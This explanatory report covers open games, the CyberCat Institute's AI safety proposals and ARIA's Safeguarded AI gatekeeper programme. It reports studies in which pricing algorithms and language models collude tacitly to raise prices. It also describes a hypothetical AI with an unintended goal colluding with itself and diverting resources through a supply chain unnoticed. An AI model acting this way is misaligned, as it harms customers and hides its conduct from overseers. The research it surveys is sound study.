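Exact inference usually takes too much computation, so programs learn approximations. In passive inference, the forward predictions are fixed and the program learns only to reverse them. Each link learns in a context made up of a prior and a function describing how its predictions turn into observations. Smithe took the idea of a context from compositional game theory. According to Hedges, it is easy to prove that the links together reach the right answer if they learn in order from last to first. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that this also holds if they all learn at once.

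In active inference the program learns its predictions and its inferences together. Hedges and Smithe conjecture, but have not proved, that compositionality then fails, because each link's inferences depend on predictions that are still changing. A system built from such links might settle on false beliefs even if its environment never changed. The conjecture does not yet involve action, which enters through an idea that Hedges credits to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A prediction such as "my arm will rise" becomes a command when the system connects it to the arm's muscles.

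Hedges also finds hope in the failure, because if the links interact in ways that no single link explains, the emergent effects might be the source of intelligence and creativity. Hedges says nothing is yet known about how such learning would behave, and presents the rest of the argument as "hot takes". The boldest is that combining deep learning, approximate Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning is the only plausible route to artificial general intelligence. None of Hedges's collaborators was as optimistic about this combination.

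### Checking strategies with the Open Game Engine

A user of the Open Game Engine describes the pieces of a game and their connections in the programming language Haskell, then supplies an initial state, a payoff function and a strategy for every player. The design note *Symbolic Open Games* sets out the check that follows. For each player, the engine:

1. holds all the other strategies fixed and plays the game up to that player's turn
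2. tries every move available to the player
3. plays the rest of the game after each move
4. compares the resulting payoffs with the payoff from the proposed strategy

If no player can do better by deviating, the strategies form an equilibrium. Otherwise, the engine reports which player would deviate, the better move, and how much that player would gain.

Checking a profile is much easier than finding an equilibrium. In a game with twenty players who each choose once between two moves, the engine has to test only twenty deviations from a given profile. But the game has more than a million possible profiles, and a failed check does not show which to try next, since one player's improvement can give another a reason to change. Even checking becomes impractical when a player has too many moves. For example, a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, may accept a number with about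 10⁷⁷ possible values. Instead of trying every move, the design note suggests using a solver that applies logic to search for a profitable deviation.

The engine's main published applications concern Ethereum, a large blockchain. The CyberCat Institute received a grant from the Ethereum Foundation to analyse incentives in smart contracts. The institute's *A software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) models a simplified version of the process by which Ethereum adds blocks of transactions. A proposer may add a block to the chain, and two validators vote on which block is the legitimate latest one. All three receive their rewards in the next round if the chain with the most votes includes the blocks they chose.

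Open games have no built-in notion of time, so the modellers analysed a single round and supplied the past and the later rewards as its context. When everyone followed the protocol honestly, the engine found no profitable deviation. They then gave the participants a chain on which the previous proposer had deliberately delayed a block, and found that the protocol was open to attack because a late block can draw votes away from the honest proposer of the next round. Earlier research had already described this weakness in a previous version of Ethereum's protocol. The CyberCat Institute warned that the software only makes models quicker to revise and cannot guarantee that they are useful.

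A commercial study had a similar result. Ethereum users pay a fluctuating fee for computation, and the company Manifold Finance wanted to let them reserve computation at the current price for later use. Bacha, Genovese and Zahn (2023), in *Using Open Games to Model Real-Life Financial Services*, found that the service makes sense only if both buyer and seller dislike risk, a conclusion already in the original proposal for the mechanism. The new model added estimates of how high the fees must be for given levels of risk aversion, which a company needs to set a price.

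### From a yes-or-no answer to a payoff

In *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine*, a June 2025 post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges explained how to make the same software learn strategies. In the theory, a strategy profile enters a closed game at the top, and the game outputs there whether the profile is an equilibrium. Hedges replaced that output with a payoff and connected it to an optimiser, a program that repeatedly adjusts the strategy to increase the payoff. The pieces of the game still join at the sides, and their backward passes calculate the long-run values. The optimiser runs outside the open games framework, which makes it faster.

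Hedges had used the idea before there was a theory to explain it. In 2019 Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss used the engine to reproduce Barfuss's model of countries that must cut emissions or risk climate collapse, and checked the results against Barfuss's own program. Hedges recalls that the first version "almost melted my CPU". Others, including Philipp Zahn, later connected open games to RLlib, an existing library of learning algorithms. Zahn did so to study collusion between pricing algorithms.

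*Reinforcement Learning for Open Games* (Karachalias and van der Silk, 2022) reports results from one such connection. The learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid each player 3, mutual defection paid each 1, and a lone defector received 5 while the other player received nothing. Against an opponent who always defected, a learner's average payoff approached 1, the best available. Against random moves, it approached 3, which is what constant defection earns. Against an opponent who copied the learner's previous move, the learner cooperated and also received 3. Two learners playing each other defected when the sequences of rounds were short but cooperated when each lasted 100 rounds.

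The largest application that Hedges describes is a pilot project with a major airline, which had been running for six months by June 2025. It sets ticket prices that change over time and account for competitors' behaviour. Hedges expects open games to outperform traditional models here because connecting flights divide the market into pieces that affect one another. The post gives no figures for revenue or accuracy to confirm this.

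The pilot can either fix the competitor's pricing strategy or let both airlines learn at once. In the first case, the airline faces an ordinary dynamic programming problem, and there are strong guarantees that learning will reach the best response. In the second, Hedges acknowledges that "there are few convergence guarantees", though in the team's experience the method usually works very well. According to Hedges, composition does not make this problem harder, but it does not remove it either. Even when learning converges, the outcome can depend on how the learners are trained, as it did for the two learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

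## What is claimed for AI alignment, and how far it has been shown

Hedges and colleagues have argued for their approach to AI safety mainly in three blog posts, which the CyberCat Institute published between December 2023 and March 2024. The institute's *Archive of category 'AI safety'* listed no other posts in November 2025. Hedges and colleagues propose to model the incentives among AI decision-makers, build preferences into neural networks, and check whether a component stays safe once it is connected to others. All three posts touch on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

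### Decisions that only look independent

The CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (December 2023) concerns markets and supply chains in which companies leave decisions to AI. The post argues that AI undermines economists' usual assumption that each company is a separate player, because competing companies may buy their software from the same supplier, as airlines do for pricing, or may all send their questions to a single model, such as GPT. The institute planned to simulate such markets and use the results to inform regulation.

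Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma follow the advice of one model, which always gives them the same answer. The usual equilibrium test still rejects mutual cooperation because either player would gain by defecting alone, even though the shared model can never produce that outcome. Categorical cybernetics can represent this case by placing one controller above both decisions. However, the modeller has to know that the decisions are linked, and they may be only partly linked in practice because companies give their models different instructions and data.

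The post also considers a more extreme case, in which a single AI with an unintended goal makes many decisions that should be independent. It could collude with itself and divert resources through a supply chain for years unnoticed. The institute presents this case as hypothetical, while its evidence for the milder problem comes from pricing software.

### Collusion in training and in the market

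In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that sellers using Q-learning settle, without communicating, on prices above the Nash equilibrium. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn asked whether these higher prices would persist outside training, since a company would probably train its algorithm privately before using it against real competitors.

The researchers trained pairs of sellers who repeatedly chose among 20 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round. They measured collusion with an index that is 0 when profits match the Nash equilibrium and 1 when the sellers earn the highest possible joint profit. After training, which took over 2 million rounds on average, the index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while before both returned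 to the high price.

The researchers then took one seller from each of two separately trained pairs, fixed their strategies and let them compete. Profits fell to about the equilibrium level. Each seller had learned responses that suited its training partner, and even pairs that had reached the same high price could respond differently to a price cut. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the index was 72% lower on average than in training.

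The CyberCat Institute's post says that the effect vanishes when the algorithms train independently, but this is true only of fixed strategies in the original design. When the sellers kept learning after they met, a fairly high level of collusion returned, but so slowly that the researchers doubted it would be feasible in a real market. Collusion also survived a change of rival when each seller could see only its own previous price, because they then had to learn simpler strategies that depended less on a particular partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues concluded that regulators should watch for companies coordinating the design of their algorithms. This supports the institute's concern about common suppliers, since companies that buy the same software also get the same design.

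The study is weaker evidence for open games, because its results do not depend on the theory of how games compose. The CyberCat Institute says its pricing research uses a learning framework built on the Open Game Engine, but the paper describes its games in standard terms and does not mention open games.

### Language models as sellers and traders

The 2023 post said that virtually nothing was known about how language models make economic decisions. Researchers have since run many experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two models to maximise long-term profit and let them set prices without communicating. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. When the researchers rewound some runs and replaced a model's written reasoning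 with text about avoiding price wars, the model set substantially higher prices. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2.

These experiments used the same model for both sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers, most of which ran on an open DeepSeek model. "Patient" sellers had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

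| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted language model | 10% |
| Two language models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning seller with a fixed strategy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |

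Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm reduced collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Prices also fell with more sellers, from 36% above the competitive level with three patient models to 3% above it with five.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested the effect of a shared model more directly, with four sellers and models from four companies. An index of 0% again meant equilibrium profit, and 100% meant monopoly profit. All-Claude markets reached 79%, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. Sellers in all-GPT markets gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the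 models they combined. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

A shared model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion. The institute was right to worry about AI pricing, but it explained only part of the problem. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so stronger versions may rank differently.

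Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. After removing the part of each trade that the gap between an asset's price and its true value could explain, they found that more capable models behaved more alike, a link the institute had not named. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to this similarity, although with only 21 pairs the test could have missed a modest effect.

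This similarity limits how far a large number of traders can cancel out one another's errors. If σ² is the variance of one trader's unexplained behaviour, N is the number of traders and ρ is the average correlation between them, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Ten independent traders would reduce the variance to 0.0021. Ten traders with this correlation reduce it only to about 0.011, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.010.

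In a simulated market where traders had accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models were trading, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Each simulated market used a single model, so the experiment shows the danger of shared misinformation but does not isolate the effect of a shared model.

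The problem is real, but researchers obtained all these results with ordinary market simulations and did not need open games to study it. This is the strongest objection to the institute's proposal. The institute's answer is that its models, though no more accurate than others, are "2 orders of magnitude faster and cheaper to build", so a model that normally takes 100 days would take one. Its post gives no timings, costs or comparison to support this, and the two later AI safety posts report no results from the planned simulations.

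### Preferences built into a network

In the CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (March 2024), Hedges turns from incentives to the design of a single AI system. The idea came from a paper on categorical deep learning by Bruno Gavranović and colleagues. Researchers already build some known facts into a neural network's architecture. A convolutional network, for example, detects the same patterns at every position in an image, so if an object moves, the network's response moves with it, whatever the network has learned. Their paper extends this approach from geometry to other kinds of structure, such as the grammar of a programming language.

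Hedges wants to do the same for preferences. In Hedges's broad sense, a system has preferences if it selects actions that bring about some states of the world and avoid others. A designer would choose the preferences, and the architecture would provably make the system act on them "no matter what it learns". This would be a first line of defence, alongside methods that supervise or interpret a system after training.

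A network's design can already limit its actions. If the last layer of a heating controller can produce only numbers between 0 and 1, no amount of training will make it output a power level of 2. But preferences concern the results of actions, and this limit alone can't guarantee that the room will not overheat, because that also depends on the weather, the insulation and the heater.

Most of the steps towards such an architecture are missing. Hedges would begin by studying how preference, which an agent's actions optimise, relates to loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A system can have a low loss and still satisfy a preference poorly. For example, a controller trained to copy a caretaker's use of the heating has a low loss if it copies accurately, even if the caretaker keeps the room too cold. One existing link between preference and loss is softmax, a standard function that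 turns scores into probabilities. If two actions have scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives the better one a probability of about 73%. That expresses a preference, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will take the better action, since it takes the worse one about 27% of the time.

The preferences also need a mathematical form. Hedges suspects that they should be coalgebraic, roughly meaning that they constrain a network's outputs, whereas the geometric structure in earlier work describes its inputs. Researchers would then have to turn this form into network layers, prove that the guarantee holds for every setting of the weights, and show that the network can still learn something useful.

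Hedges also raises the strongest objection to the idea. An agent can act only on its internal model of the world, so the guarantee is only as good as that model. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads five degrees too high. When the room is at 17 degrees, the sensor reads 22, and the heating stays off until the real temperature falls below 15. A proof that the thermostat always heats the room when the reading is below 20 would be correct, but the room would still be cold. Hedges adds that a more sophisticated agent might systematically deceive itself for long-term gain, as many people do.

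One possible remedy is for people to write the world model by hand, which Hedges calls "an absolutely monumental task". The other is for the agent to learn it by methods with proven accuracy. Hedges is more optimistic about learning, but thinks invariant preferences will be necessary in either case.

The project had no funding when Hedges proposed it. In July 2026 the CyberCat Institute did not list it among its projects, and the institute's AI safety archive contains no post since the proposal with a theorem or an experiment. Commercial support for the underlying ideas has also had problems. Symbolica, a company that raised money based on categorical deep learning, received a further $30 million from Vinod Khosla and hired several category theorists, including Ghani. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) reports that Symbolica's founder was never fully convinced by the approach and later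 dismissed some of the theorists.

### Staying safe among other machines

Jade Master's *How to Stay Locally Safe in a Global World* (January 2024) asks when a component that is safe alone remains safe in company. Master treats each component x as a machine with a set of states, some of which form a safe set P. For any set of states A, let ■(A) be the set of all states that the machine could enter in one step from A. Starting from a set I, the machine can reach

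I ∪ ■(I) ∪ ■(■(I)) ∪ …

It is safe if all of these states are in P.

Other machines complicate this, because a state of one can cause a change in another. Master combines all the machines and their connections into a total machine. The set I is "locally safe in a global context" if no sequence of steps in the total machine, starting from I, can put x into a state outside P. (Master's formula compares the states of every machine with P, so it works only if one restricts it to the states of x.)

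Suppose a pump can be off, running or overpressured, and only the first two states are safe. On its own, it only switches between off and running, so it stays safe. When it is connected to a valve, a running pump may cause the valve to shut, and a shut valve may cause the pump to become overpressured. The pump is then no longer safe, because it can go from off to running and, once the valve shuts, to overpressured. If an engineer changes the valve's effect on the pump so that a shut valve turns the pump off, the pump is safe again.

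The total machine may be too large to search directly, so Master proposes to follow the connections instead. For each path that starts and ends at x, one works out which states of x it can produce from I. The component is safe if every path leads only to states in P. This could save computation because one can ignore any machine from which no path leads back to x and, after changing one connection as the engineer did, reuse the results for the others. Master does not estimate the saving. Networks with loops have infinitely many paths, so the method also needs a rule for when to stop.

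Master describes the proof that the two methods agree as "half-completed". A more serious limitation is that each step depends on the state of only one machine. In the example, a shut valve can cause overpressure even if the pump is off, because the model cannot represent a danger that arises only when the valve is shut while the pump is running. Representing such a danger would require tracking combinations of states. Two machines with 1,000 states each have a million combinations, but only 2,000 states in Master's total machine. Emergent dangers often depend on such combinations, and a saving in computation would matter most in those cases.

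### Glaive and Safeguarded AI

Master's work belongs to a wider attempt to apply category theory to AI safety. In May 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the Topos Institute, a centre for category theory, held a joint online summit. The lecturers included Baez and Hedges's collaborator Toby Smithe. Hirsh, the summit's official recorder, wrote in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that category theorists often questioned the concepts that safety researchers brought to them. When a safety researcher talked about controlling AI, for example, a category theorist would ask whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists, but in most of these conversations did not hear them offer tools.

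Some category theorists have since started to build tools. In February 2025, Baez listed Hedges, Ghani and Master among the people working for the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (Glaive), a non-profit company. Glaive received money from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Master and Zans Mihejevs led Glaive's project to design a programming language that could express more of category theory than existing languages can. Baez did not list Hedges as part of the project team. By August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page marked the project as closed.

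ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use models of the world and mathematical proofs to check what other AI systems do. In November 2025 it dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. His successor, Ammann, reported in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that by May 2026 ARIA had moved the £18 million for that strand to mathematical tools for checking software and other systems. Ammann also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in 2027.

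In a comment on Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Capucci, who has his own project in the programme, described the category theorists' task as producing "a toolkit for compositional modeling and verification". He said much of the work combines existing methods. The programme's results will not be about open games. Success would show that category theory is useful for checking systems, but it would not confirm any particular theory of agents or their incentives.

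### Goals as given

A general objection to all this work is that it assumes the goals or safety requirements have already been specified. An open game starts with a selection function for each player, invariant preferences with a designer's choice, and Master's method with a set of safe states. Alignment researchers also have to find out what people want and make sure that a trained system pursues it. Baez similarly said in the online discussion *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026) that Safeguarded AI is "not exactly about 'AI alignment'", because it develops ways to tell an AI exactly what to do and check that it complies. ARIA's revised thesis treats the choice of acceptable risks as a separate problem, which needs public deliberation and the social sciences as well as mathematics.

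The best reply is that incentives between agents are a problem even when every agent has the goal its owner intended. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, each model pursued profit as instructed, and customers paid more as a result. Better instructions may not prevent this. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. But Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which banning collusion in the instructions did not reduce it between language models, while outside enforcement did.
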